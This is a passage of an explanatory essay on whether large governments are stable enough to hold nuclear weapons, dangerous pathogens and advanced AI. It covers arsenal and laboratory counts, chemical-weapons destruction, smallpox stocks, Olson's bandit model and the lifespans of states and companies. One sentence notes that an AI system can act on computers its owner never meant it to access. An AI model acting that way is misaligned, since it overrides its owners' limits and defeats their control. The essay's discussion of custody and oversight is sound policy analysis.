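# Are large governments stable enough to be good custodians of dangerous technologies?

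## What the claim says and what would count as good custody

Nuclear weapons, dangerous pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could each kill enormous numbers of people through misuse or accident. A custodian is the organisation that holds such a technology and decides who may use it and how. Custody means keeping the technology secure, safe from accident and usable only by those entitled to use it. As far as anyone knows, states have had custody of every nuclear weapon since 1945. Government, university and company laboratories hold dangerous pathogens, and companies hold nearly all advanced AI.

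Some people think that last arrangement is a mistake. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in 2026 that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", as quoted in The Strategist's *Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The policy analyst Adam Thierer is skeptical of such proposals. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he writes that every technological revolution brings calls for governments to manage or even own the powerful new technology in the name of safety.

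Written out as an argument, the case for states runs like this:

1. Large governments are stable, on average.
2. A stable holder keeps better control of what it holds.
3. So dangerous technology is safer with large governments than with anyone else.

The conclusion follows only if "stable" means the same thing in the first line as in the second, and it often doesn't. Someone who finds the first line obvious is probably thinking that the United States and China will still exist in thirty years. The second line also requires that the chain of command, the rules people obey and the money for safety work hold up.

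### Four kinds of stability and three kinds of size

A state is the lasting political unit, though it can end, as the Soviet Union did in 1991, leaving nuclear weapons on the territory of four successor states. A regime is the set of rules by which a state is governed. Pakistan's regime changed but the state continued when the army took power in October 1999, seventeen months after the country's nuclear tests of May 1998. A government, in the narrow sense, is the people in office at a given time. Britain had three prime ministers in 2022 without any change of state or regime.

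A policy can outlast the leaders who made it, or end while the state survives. In 2021 the British government announced that it would stop publishing how many nuclear weapons it had. Kristensen and Korda (2026) record in *World nuclear forces* that later governments reaffirmed the decision in 2023 and 2025. By then the prime minister had changed three times and the governing party once. New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 with no replacement, though both states were as durable as ever. A durable policy can also be bad for custody. The British decision makes it hard for outsiders to confirm whether the stockpile is growing.

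"Large" is nearly as ambiguous, since it can refer to population, wealth, administrative capacity or military power. India has the largest population in the world. Germany is wealthy and can pay for and staff complicated public bodies, but it has no nuclear weapons of its own. Russia's economy is smaller than Germany's at market exchange rates, but Russia and the United States together own almost 86 per cent of the world's nuclear warheads.

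Wealth and administration have the most plausible link to good custody, since guards, engineers and inspectors cost money. Population has hardly any link. Military power discourages attack from outside but also means more weapons to look after. But wealth buys less competence than one might expect. The Sentinel, America's next land-based nuclear missile, is at least four years late and about 81 per cent over its original cost. Kristensen and Korda attribute this to poor work by contractors and unrealistic planning.

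Even if governments are good custodians "on average", the risk that at least one fails grows with the number of holders. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of nine holders has one chance in 200 of losing control in any given year, independently of the others. Each then has about a 78 per cent chance of getting through fifty years without a failure, but the chance that all nine do is about 10 per cent. When a technology can do its damage in a single lapse, the number of holders therefore matters as well as their quality.

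### The three technologies and who holds them

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from a chain reaction in plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Making either material takes large industrial plants that are expensive and hard to hide, which is a good part of why only nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Kristensen and Korda, who compile the yearly count for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, estimate that these states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, available for use, and the rest awaited dismantling. About 4,012 were on missiles or at bases with aircraft, and between 2,100 and 2,200 of those were on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian. These estimates are somewhat uncertain and are getting harder to check, because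 the nuclear-armed states are becoming more secretive and the end of New START removed the official American and Russian figures.

Dangerous biological agents are viruses, bacteria and toxins that can cause severe disease. Viruses and bacteria can multiply, so a thief needs only a small sample, and an escaped pathogen can spread by itself. A 1972 treaty bans biological weapons, but doctors and vaccine developers still need to work with many of the same organisms. The most dangerous work takes place at biosafety level 4 (BSL-4), the highest level of containment. Medical Xpress' *Boom in labs handling dangerous pathogens* (2023) reports that the number of BSL-4 laboratories in operation, under construction or planned rose from 59 in 23 countries in 2021 to 69 in 27 countries in 2023. According to King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* (2023), over 60 per cent of BSL-4 laboratories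 are government-run public health institutions, and about three-quarters of those in operation are in cities. The same researchers warn that oversight has not kept up with the growth. Most of these laboratories already belong to governments, so state ownership has evidently not been enough to ensure adequate oversight.

One step down, ownership is more mixed. In testimony to the US Congress, Koblentz (2023) counted 57 laboratories in 28 countries that describe themselves as enhanced level 3, meaning level 3 with extra precautions for especially risky research. Government public health bodies and universities each ran 40 per cent of them. In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates who may have the most dangerous agents and toxins, listed 230 registered organisations in 2024. Academic institutions made up 36 per cent, state, local and other non-federal government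 bodies 29 per cent, commercial firms 17 per cent, the federal government 13 per cent and private bodies 5 per cent. A choice between "the state" and "private hands" is therefore too crude to describe existing ownership in biology.

An advanced AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training it on vast amounts of data. Training requires large quantities of specialised chips, but the finished weights are easy to copy, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 95 notable models in 2025, 87 of them from industry and one from a university. OpenAI produced 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. By country, the United States led with 50, followed by China with 30. The list is hand-picked and would not include a secret state programme,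 but nothing public suggests that any government has a model to match the companies' best. Zvi's *AI #195* covers the strongest new models of November 2026, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Stanford HAI also found that the most capable models are now the least transparent, with several leading companies withholding the size of their models and training data.

AI also poses a difficulty that warheads and viruses don't. An AI system can take its own actions on computers its owner never meant it to access, so its custodian has to keep control of the system as well as the people around it.

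### What a custodian has to do

Good custody involves six tasks:

- The custodian must last, or hand over to a successor in good order, for as long as the technology stays dangerous.
- It must keep control in a crisis, such as a coup, a disputed succession or a war. For weapons this depends on use control: the codes, locks and procedures that stop anyone using a weapon without a valid order.
- It must avoid accidents. Some of these come from carelessness, but others are what specialists call normal accidents, which arise from the complexity and tight linkage of a system even when people run it well.
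- It must prevent theft, by its own staff as well as by outsiders.
- It must accept correction, which means that somebody outside can discover its mistakes and make it fix them.
- It must resist capture, the use of a public body's powers for a narrower interest, whether a company's, an agency's or a ruler's.

Only the first of these is stability in the everyday sense. A state can last for centuries while its laboratories leak and its officials sell secrets, and a company that closes can still have been a good custodian if it passes its materials to a competent successor.

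The tasks can also conflict. Military planners face the always/never dilemma, in which weapons must always work when properly ordered and never otherwise, but measures that serve one aim can weaken the other. An extra lock, for example, makes an unauthorised launch less likely but also makes an authorised one less certain. Secrecy helps against thieves and spies, but inspectors, legislators and journalists can't correct problems they can't see. Bringing in private expertise may reduce accidents but make capture more likely. In an article about a quarrel between AI companies and the Pentagon, Fortune (2026) described long-standing warnings of "industrial capture", in which a few companies develop powerful AI in close partnership with governments and its safety comes to depend on those companies' incentives.

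A single grade for a custodian would therefore mislead. A state might be very good at lasting but bad at correcting its mistakes, and how much that matters will depend on the technology. A warhead can sit in a bunker for decades with few changes, while a company may replace an AI model within months. For AI, the ability to spot and correct mistakes quickly probably matters more than longevity.

### Compared with whom?

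No custodian is perfectly safe, so large governments should be judged against the alternatives. The main ones are private companies, smaller states, joint international bodies, and having no custodian, as when a developer releases the technology openly.

Companies are the obvious alternative to large governments as custodians of AI, but for nuclear weapons the realistic alternative has been a smaller state, such as Israel or North Korea, which both have small populations and nuclear warheads. Joint bodies for advanced AI are mostly still proposals. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* weighs up the idea and includes a draft treaty in plain English, though its author presents it as unfinished work. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that a scenario in which AGI leads to a world government strengthens the case for the first AGI project belonging to governments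 rather than companies, and to a coalition of democracies rather than one country, though it doesn't claim that this scenario settles the matter.

Open release of AI models is already common. In 2025, publishing the weights for anyone to use, change and pass on was the second most common way to offer a notable model, by Stanford HAI's count. The most common, used for 45 of the 95 models, was to keep the weights and let customers send requests to the model. Once weights are published, they have no custodian, because no one can recall the copies.

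States can also control a technology without holding it. They can ban it, as they have banned chemical weapons, a power that If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* notes is not new. They can also leave it with the companies that hold it and supervise them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed compulsory audits, independent evaluators inside the companies and an official power to block a model, as Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026) reports. The American government has so far settled for less. In September 2026 it signed a voluntary accord with leading AI companies, whose terms Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." By December the companies had agreed to hire outside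 auditors before the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Fortune (2026) reported that Altman told his staff OpenAI would control the technical safeguards even on models it supplied to the Pentagon, and that the government would not force a model to do a task it refused. Other proposals would transfer some or all ownership to the government. Altman has reportedly floated a 5 per cent government stake in leading AI companies, and *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) demands outright nationalisation. A person can favour strict regulation and still oppose state custody, so an argument for one doesn't automatically support the other.

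### Two places to start

People who lean towards states tend to begin by arguing that companies have reasons to hurry that governments lack, because companies have to raise money and beat their competitors to the next release. They also argue that fewer governments than firms could hold such a technology, which lowers the chance that one of the holders will be reckless or malicious.

Both points have some merit, but the nuclear record weakens the first. All nine nuclear-armed states strengthened their arsenals in 2025, and the number of usable warheads rose by roughly 130 in a year. Governments may not fear bankruptcy, but they do fear each other, and that can rush them just as much. The drawback of having fewer holders is that each has more power. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* examines whether Western countries should merge their AGI efforts into one. It finds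 the overall effect very unclear, but tentatively guesses that merging would be bad because it would concentrate power.

The nuclear record can show how well states have looked after the most destructive things they own, but not whether private owners would have done better or worse. People who distrust states point out that every known nuclear warhead exists because a government ordered it, and that no company has ever assembled anything comparable. This is a serious objection, but no government would let a company keep a nuclear arsenal, so nobody knows what companies would have done with the chance. Comparing the two kinds of owner requires evidence from fields where both have run the same sort of facility.

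## Reasons to prefer a state, and the record that supports them

Unlike companies and universities, states can lawfully use force, raise taxes and sign treaties, and some answer to voters. The people who run them may also have more reason to think about the distant future. These differences give five reasons to expect states to be good custodians, and the record behind some of these reasons is impressive.

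### Keeping others out

The sociologist Max Weber described the state in 1919 as the body that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of force within a territory. This matters for custody because one owner's care does little good if another owner is careless. A company that guards its own laboratory perfectly still has no power over a rival's, whereas a state can license, inspect or close both. The United States used this power in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made the government the only lawful owner of plutonium and enriched uranium in the country. Private ownership stayed illegal until 1964.

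Few states have acquired nuclear weapons, even though no state has a monopoly of force over the others. In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President John F. Kennedy warned that there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There were six in 1975, or seven counting India, which had tested a device but had no arsenal. There are nine today.

The historian Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, describes the considerable American effort behind this. Until the mid-1960s most officials in Washington regretted the spread of the bomb but thought they could do little about it. Secretary of State Dean Rusk even suggested giving nuclear weapons to friendly countries such as India and Japan. After China's first test, in October 1964, President Lyndon Johnson asked a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary, to work out a response. The committee considered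 options ranging from forcibly disarming nuclear states, including allies, to helping more countries get the bomb. It recommended making non-proliferation a far higher priority and pursuing it by every means short of preventive attack. Johnson adopted the policy, which prepared the ground for the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

The United States used both threats and promises to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. In the 1970s it put heavy pressure on Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. It also strengthened its commitment to defend West Germany, partly so that the West Germans would feel less need for a bomb of their own. And it worked with the Soviet Union, its chief enemy, to restrain countries on both sides of the Cold War.

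It is hard to say how much these efforts achieved, because nobody knows how many countries would have built the bomb without them. Gavin thinks that fears of proliferation were overstated. If so, the gap between Kennedy's figures and the real ones is partly due to a bad forecast. He also argues that the United States acted less from fear of nuclear war than from a wish to keep its freedom of action, since even a weak country with a bomb could deter it. A state with that motive will work hard to disarm others but has no reason to disarm itself. It may also do great harm in the process. Gavin notes that fear of new nuclear threats seemed to drive much of the case for the war against Iraq in 2003.

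The monopoly of force also works much better on some technologies than on others. In the 1990s the American government used arms export laws to try to stop strong encryption software from leaving the country. The software spread anyway, and in 2000 the government dropped most of the restrictions. The same government had kept plutonium out of private hands, but encryption software was harder to control because anyone could copy it.

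### Olson's stationary bandit

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) that a ruler with so much power has reason to look after what they rule, even if they aren't a good person.

He begins with roving bandits. A gang passing through a village takes everything it can carry, because the next gang would take whatever it left. The villagers expect this, so they grow little and save nothing, and soon there is hardly anything to steal. A gang leader strong enough to settle down and drive the others off does better by taxing the villagers than by plundering them. Taking everything this year would leave him nothing to take next year, but if he takes only a fixed share, they will plant more, and his share of a good harvest will be worth more than the whole of a poor one.

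The same reasoning leads him to spend money on his subjects. Martin McGuire and Olson worked this out formally in 1996. A ruler who collects a share *t* of all income will pay for roads, irrigation or policing until the last dollar he spends raises total income by 1/*t* dollars. If he collects half, he stops when another dollar of spending would add only two dollars of income. He therefore spends less than his subjects would want but much more than a roving bandit would. Olson called such a ruler's stake in the whole economy an "encompassing interest". His example was Feng Yuxiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed his territory heavily but suppressed roving bandits. Feng's subjects apparently much preferred him to the bandits.

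This argument depends on the ruler expecting to stay in power. An estate might be worth 100 and yield 8 a year in tax. If the ruler has a 2 per cent chance of losing power each year, he can expect about fifty years of tax, or 400, so he leaves the estate alone. If the chance is 20 per cent, he can expect about five years of tax, or 40, and gains more by seizing the estate today. The break-even point is 8 per cent. This calculation ignores most people's preference for money now over money later, which would make seizure more tempting. An insecure king therefore behaves like a roving bandit, even if his family has ruled for centuries.

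If the model holds for weapons, a secure ruler will pay for locks and guards and avoid wars that could destroy his tax base. China under Mao Zedong fits fairly well. As Gavin recounts, it had fought American troops in Korea and attacked India, and Mao spoke recklessly about prevailing in a nuclear war. But it built few nuclear weapons and never used one. Bashar al-Assad of Syria fits the other half of the model. Rozei (2023), in *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*, reports that investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the international inspectorate, found that his forces used chemical weapons on several occasions between 2013 and 2018, while he was fighting a civil war for his survival. Two cases prove little, and Mao's China was also too poor to build a large arsenal quickly.

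A bigger problem is that the ruler bears only part of the harm. Suppose a safety programme costs 10 million dollars a year and prevents, on average, 30 million dollars of damage, half of it abroad. A ruler who collects half his country's income bears only 7.5 million of that damage, so he won't pay for the programme, even though it would prevent 15 million dollars of damage in his own country alone. With a weapon or a pathogen that could kill people everywhere, most of the damage may occur abroad.

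A ruler can have the right incentives and still not know what is going on. Matt Korda, quoted in SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), warns of a drift towards authoritarianism in some nuclear-armed states. He says that leaders in such systems may not get accurate information in a nuclear crisis, and that nobody should assume they will act rationally. A dictator who has frightened all his rivals into silence may be very secure in Olson's sense, but his engineers are probably also too frightened to tell him about problems.

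### Paying for decades of clean-up

Dangerous materials keep costing money long after anyone wants them. Somebody has to guard old nerve gas, check it for leaks and eventually destroy it. No customer will pay for this, but a state can fund it from taxes every year.

The best example is the destruction of the world's declared chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, requires its members to declare their stocks and destroy them under inspection. Eight countries declared stockpiles. On 7 July 2023 workers in Kentucky destroyed the last declared weapon, a rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin. OPCW (2023) put the total destroyed since 1997 at 72,304 tonnes. Nearly all of it had belonged to Russia, which had declared about 40,000 tonnes, and the United States, which had declared nearly 30,000.

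The American part took far longer and cost far more than planned. In 1985 Congress ordered the Army to finish by September 1994, and the Army expected to spend 1.7 billion dollars. A decade later the estimate had reached 11.9 billion and the completion date had moved to 2004, as GAO, the auditing office of Congress, reported in 1995. The treaty set a deadline of 2007, which its members later extended to 2012 and then to September 2023. Arms Control Association's *The Final Push for U.S. Chemical Weapons Demilitarization* (2022) puts the total since 1986 at more than 41.7 billion dollars, adjusted for inflation. That is the association's own sum of the money Congress voted, but an independent expert quoted in Axios' *U.S. destroys last of massive chemical weapons stockpile* (2023) gave a similar figure, about 40 billion. In real terms the work cost roughly ten times the first estimate.

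Part of the trouble was that the designers had built these weapons to explode and had given no thought to taking them apart. In some old shells, the mustard agent had also turned solid, so workers couldn't drain it. Destroying the last tenth of the stockpile alone cost more than 13.5 billion dollars, according to officials in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Senior Officials Host Media Roundtable*. One of them said that even in 2018 it was unclear whether the programme would succeed.

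Still, the policy succeeded, and it was unusually durable. Congress kept funding it under seven presidents of both parties, from the order to the last rocket. A private firm with a worthless product and a 40-billion-dollar bill would have had every reason to declare bankruptcy instead.

Russia depended much more on outside help. A shortage of money delayed its start, and the United States supplied funds and technical assistance. Russia opened its first destruction plant in 2002, had destroyed about 30 per cent of its stock by 2009 and 85 per cent by 2015, and finished in September 2017, as Arms Control Today recorded. The Russian case is therefore weaker evidence that a large state will pay for its own clean-up, though it may show that a rich state will sometimes pay for a rival's.

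Delay was itself dangerous. At a storage site in Maryland, the Army kept mustard agent outdoors in bulk containers with limited protection. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, it hurried to destroy the agent, which was still there sixteen years after Congress had ordered the whole stockpile destroyed.

Governments may also hold chemical weapons that they never declared. Inspectors can verify that a government has destroyed what it listed, but an incomplete list is much harder to detect. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and declared chemical weapons at 26 locations. Assad fell in December 2024, and Associated Press (2026) reported that in May 2026 inspectors in Syria found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets that his government had never declared. Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that some of the rockets were of the type used in the 2013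 attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. The United States also accuses Russia of keeping an undeclared stock and of using the nerve agent Novichok in 2018 against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England. North Korea, which never joined the treaty, may have around 5,000 tonnes of chemical weapons.

### Bargaining weapons away

A country that disarms alone may leave itself vulnerable to its rival. If both disarm together and each can check on the other, neither has to take that risk. Governments can make this kind of agreement because they can commit their whole armies to it and let inspectors in.

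Nuclear weapons are the largest example. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the world had about 70,300 warheads at the peak in 1986. By January 2026 it had 12,187, about 83 per cent fewer.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) attributes the enormous cuts in American and Russian nuclear arsenals to arms control treaties. Kristensen and colleagues object that officials like to credit current or recent agreements, although most of the reduction took place in the 1990s. The two views can be reconciled, because Washington and Moscow signed important treaties in 1987 and 1991, just before the steepest fall. But those treaties limited missiles, bombers and the warheads assigned to them, and didn't require either country to destroy the warheads. In the autumn of 1991 the American and Soviet presidents also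 withdrew thousands of short-range weapons without a treaty. Much of the fall therefore came from decisions each government made for itself as the Cold War was ending.

The world's total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but slowly. It dropped by 144 in the year to January 2026, according to L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* (2026). The United States and Russia are slowly dismantling warheads they retired long ago, which for now outweighs the growth in usable ones. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia has about 1,020 retired warheads left and dismantles between 50 and 200 a year, so its backlog could be gone in five to twenty years. SIPRI expects the world total to start rising soon, because dismantlement is slowing and new deployments are speeding up. China is adding warheads faster than any other country, and in March 2026 President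 Emmanuel Macron announced that France would also enlarge its arsenal.

Dismantling a warhead doesn't end the need for custody either. A plant in Texas stores roughly 20,000 plutonium cores from old American warheads. The government must guard them for as long as they exist, and it could reuse some in new weapons.

Bargaining over nuclear weapons has nearly stopped. In May 2026, the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. When New START expired, Russian officials said they would keep to its limits for as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*. Either government can quickly end an arrangement like that.

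Gavin even wonders whether some earlier bargains were worth the trouble. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks of the 1970s angered the Soviet military and worried America's European allies. He suggests the talks may have helped undermine the détente they were meant to support, a possibility he leaves for historians to test in the archives.

South Africa went further than any of the larger powers, and without negotiating a deal. It is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then given them all up. (Ukraine also gave up weapons, but it had inherited them from the Soviet Union.) By the end of the 1980s the white-minority government had six finished bombs and parts for a seventh. F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and ordered the programme closed. Technicians took the bombs apart, and in July 1991 South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. De Klerk did not tell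 parliament about the bombs until March 1993. International inspectors then examined what was left of the programme. The first election open to all adults followed in April 1994, and Nelson Mandela became president.

De Klerk's government had several reasons to disarm. Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, so the military threat was shrinking, and disarmament would help to end the country's isolation. Many observers also suspect that the government didn't want to leave nuclear weapons to a black-majority successor. The result was excellent custody, because no bombs were left to lose during a tense change of regime. But it is weak evidence for the stability of governments, because this one gave up its weapons when it could see the end of its own rule approaching. It also kept the highly enriched uranium, which still needed guards.

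### Courts, legislatures and voters

Another advantage of a democratic state is that people outside the organisation can force it to change. A court can halt a project, a legislature can cut off its money and voters can remove the people responsible.

Public pressure helped change how the United States destroyed its chemical weapons. The Army wanted to burn them. People who lived near the storage sites feared what would come out of the chimneys, and the Army's assurances became less convincing after nerve agent escaped from a chimney in March 1994 and the Environmental Protection Agency fined the Army. Citizens' groups sued, testified at hearings and lobbied Congress. Congress forbade the Army to move the weapons between sites and ordered it to study other methods. For the last two sites, in Colorado and Kentucky, the Army gave up incineration and let local people help choose the replacement.

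The replacement was neutralisation. Machines drained the agent from each weapon and mixed it with hot water and a caustic chemical, which broke it down into a much less toxic liquid. In Colorado, microbes then digested that liquid. In Kentucky, the planned second step proved less safe than the designers had hoped, and the plant instead sent its liquid to another site, where a contractor burned it.

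It is debatable whether the residents made things safer. They stopped the Army from imposing a method it had picked without asking them, but officials say that incineration had worked safely elsewhere, and every year of delay left live weapons in storage. GAO listed public concern about incineration, environmental procedure and new legal requirements among the main causes of rising costs and delays. Answering to the public will sometimes make a custodian slower and more expensive, and will not always make it safer.

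Secrecy can remove the advantage entirely, because people can't vote or sue over a danger they don't know about. The residents of Kentucky could object to incineration because they knew that the weapons were there and what the Army planned to do with them. South Africans never voted on whether to build nuclear weapons, and their parliament learned of them only after technicians had dismantled them. A legislative committee can preserve some oversight by meeting in private, but its members then can't tell the public what worries them.

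Democracies also change how much they reveal. The United States published the size of its nuclear stockpile from 2010 to 2018 and stopped in 2019. The Biden administration resumed publication in 2021, withheld the next figures, and released numbers again in 2024. France announced in 2026 that it would stop publishing figures for its arsenal.

If being answerable to a court were all that mattered, a company might be a better custodian than the US government. Under American law, nobody can sue the federal government unless it has consented to such suits, and it can ask a judge to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets. A company has no automatic right to either protection.

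### Smallpox

The United States and Russia keep the smallpox virus by international agreement, which makes it a good test of how far people trust states. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Laboratories around the world then destroyed their samples or handed them over, until only two approved collections remained. The American collection is at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta. The Soviet collection was in Moscow until 1994, when Russia moved it to Vector, a state laboratory in Siberia.

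In 1996 the WHO's member states agreed that both countries should destroy their collections in June 1999. They then postponed the date, and in 2002 they allowed the two laboratories to keep the virus for research without setting a new date for its destruction. They have discussed the question many times since, and both laboratories still have the virus.

Supporters of keeping the live smallpox virus say that someone may have a hidden stock. This is plausible, because the Soviet Union secretly worked on smallpox as a weapon. If the disease returned, doctors would need drugs and vaccines that work against it, and researchers can test those properly only on the live virus. They tested tecovirimat this way, an antiviral drug that American regulators approved in 2018.

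Those who want the virus destroyed answer that most of the useful research is finished, that vaccines exist, and that the next outbreak could come from the collections themselves. They add that scientists have the virus's full genetic sequence and could rebuild it in an emergency. In 2018 Canadian scientists reported building horsepox, a related virus, from pieces of DNA ordered by post. If others can do the same with smallpox, keeping the last samples brings less benefit, but destroying them also offers less protection.

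No known outbreak has come from either state's approved collection, and WHO teams inspect both sites regularly. But in 2014 staff at a government laboratory in Maryland found six vials of smallpox in a cold room, apparently left there since the 1950s. Tests showed that two held live virus. In 2019 a gas explosion started a fire at Vector, though the Russian authorities said that it had not affected any dangerous pathogens. Nearly every country has a say in the WHO's assembly, but none can make the United States or Russia destroy its collection. People who think the collections should have been destroyed in 1999 therefore see the strength and permanence of the two states as a problem.

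### How much of this was stability?

Durable institutions clearly helped in some of these cases. The American disposal programme needed a government that would keep funding it for almost four decades. American promises to defend West Germany or South Korea were more credible because people expected the United States to last long enough to keep them.

Other cases count against stability as the main cause of good custody, because progress came around times of political upheaval. Warhead numbers fell fastest in the 1990s, just after the Soviet Union collapsed, while Russia was poor and politically chaotic. Despite a complete change of regime, Russia finished destroying its chemical stockpile six years before the United States finished destroying its smaller one. South Africa disarmed shortly before its own change of regime. In Syria, inspectors found the hidden chemical weapons only after the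 regime fell.

Treaties explain only part of the difference. In the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The year the US finally destroyed all of its chemical weapons*, John Gilbert, a retired Air Force colonel, praises the Chemical Weapons Convention as one of the very few disarmament treaties that countries still actively verify. The convention gave governments deadlines and inspectors, but Congress had ordered the American stockpile destroyed twelve years before the convention took effect. It probably also helped that generals had come to doubt the military value of chemical weapons. No nuclear-armed state has similar doubts about its nuclear weapons, and negotiators have had far less success with those.

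Physics has limited the spread of nuclear weapons at least as much as policy has. The plants that make bomb material are hard to hide, so other governments have time to notice them and apply pressure. That would have been much harder if the essential ingredient had been a computer file.

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Some people credit deterrence, meaning that leaders held back because they feared retaliation. Gavin doubts that anyone can know. The Soviet Union was exhausted and the United States had no interest in conquest, so they might have avoided a major war even without the bomb. The crises over Berlin and Cuba might never have happened if nuclear weapons hadn't existed. He adds that the archives show those crises were more dangerous than people believed at the time, and that both sides had frightening accidents and false alarms. Because we have only one history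 to look at, we can't tell from this record whether states were careful or lucky.

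## How long states, governments and companies last

The case for state custody begins with the claim that large governments are stable, on average. Researchers have tested similar claims with survival analysis, statistical methods also used to study how long patients live and how long machines run.

The central idea is the hazard rate, the chance that something still in existence ends within the next year. If 60 of the 1,000 companies trading in January are gone a year later, the hazard rate is 6 per cent. In people it rises with age, roughly doubling every six or seven years according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). Other things don't age in this sense. An old wine glass in a restaurant is about as likely to break tonight as a new one.

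If the hazard rate stays constant at *h*, the chance of lasting *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*. The average lifespan is about 1/*h* years, and the half-life, the time it takes for half of a group to disappear, is about 0.69/*h*. A rate of 1 per cent a year gives an average lifespan of 100 years and a half-life of 69.

### Do states weaken with age?

*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) used the start and end dates of 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800 to work out how a state's risk of ending changed with age. The risk rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off, whereas it would have stayed constant if states didn't age.

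Luke Kemp, one of the researchers, describes the team's checks in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025). The team found the same pattern in a second database with 291 entries. The pattern also held when they left out dynasties, which often collapse because of succession problems. Where historians disagree about dates, such as the end of the Byzantine Empire, the team used both early and late estimates.

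These statistics can't show why older states were more fragile. The researchers suggest growing inequality, environmental damage and rulers who extract too much from their subjects. They also point to two early farming societies, in Neolithic Europe and the American Southwest, whose populations recovered more slowly from droughts and other shocks just before they collapsed. Scheffer accepts that such examples are not proof, according to Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023).

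Two other researchers found that empires don't become more likely to collapse as they age. Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, concluded that an empire's risk of collapse didn't depend on its age. His sample was small, with 41 empires that lasted 220 years on average (Discover, *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*). Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the analysis with 168 empires and found an average lifespan of 298 years. A constant hazard rate fitted his data well, though he notes that a good fit doesn't prove the rate was constant.

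Part of the disagreement may come from different definitions of a single state. Ciliberti treats the Roman and Byzantine Empires as one empire but counts each Chinese dynasty separately. One of his longest-lived cases is Elam, in what is now Iran, which lasted about 2,000 years. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) leaves out Elam and 29 other cases whose dates or existence were too uncertain. Kemp also warns that an "end" in his data can be a total collapse, a change like Rome's from republic to empire, or a Chinese warlord's seizure of the throne. Only the first is clearly the end of a state. CSER, the Cambridge research centre that hosts the data, also offers a stricter version, in which a state ends only when it loses its independence for more than 25 years.

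The choice between these findings affects how one ranks today's nuclear powers. The United States is 250 years old, so on Scheffer's curve its risk would have levelled off at a high level. Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all date in their present form from 1947 or later, so their risk would still be lower, but rising. If Arbesman and Ciliberti are right, age is irrelevant. None of these three analyses of states and empires supports the popular idea, which *Theories and Models* traces to Benoit Mandelbrot and Nassim Taleb, that institutions "age in reverse", so that the longer one has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue.

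All this evidence is an unreliable guide to modern states. Scheffer's team left out states after 1800, partly because many still exist and because conditions had changed so much. Scheffer told Resource that modern technology and economic cooperation may make states more stable, and that nobody knows whether the two-century pattern still applies. With that caveat, the averages of 220 and 298 years imply a hazard rate of 0.3 to 0.5 per cent a year.

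### Listed companies

Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, applied the same methods to 26,561 companies on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born when its sales first appeared in their database and as dead when they stopped appearing. A company's risk of dying in a given year was roughly the same at every age and in every industry. Slightly fewer companies than expected died in their first few years, perhaps because they had just raised money from investors.

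Half of the companies were gone after about 10.5 years. Methods that include the nearly 7,000 companies still reporting sales in 2009 give half-lives between 10.5 and 12 years. Ignoring those companies lowers the estimate to 7 years, because it leaves out many of the longest-lived ones. A half-life of 10.5 years means a hazard rate of about 6.4 per cent a year, at least fourteen times the rate for ancient empires.

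But most of these companies didn't fail. About 45 per cent of the "deaths" were mergers or takeovers, and only 8 per cent were bankruptcies or liquidations. Another 15 per cent of the companies had left the stock market and may have continued as private companies. At these rates, about 96 of every 100 companies would disappear from the database within fifty years, including 43 through merger or takeover, 8 through bankruptcy or liquidation, and about 27 for reasons classed as "other", which may include more failures.

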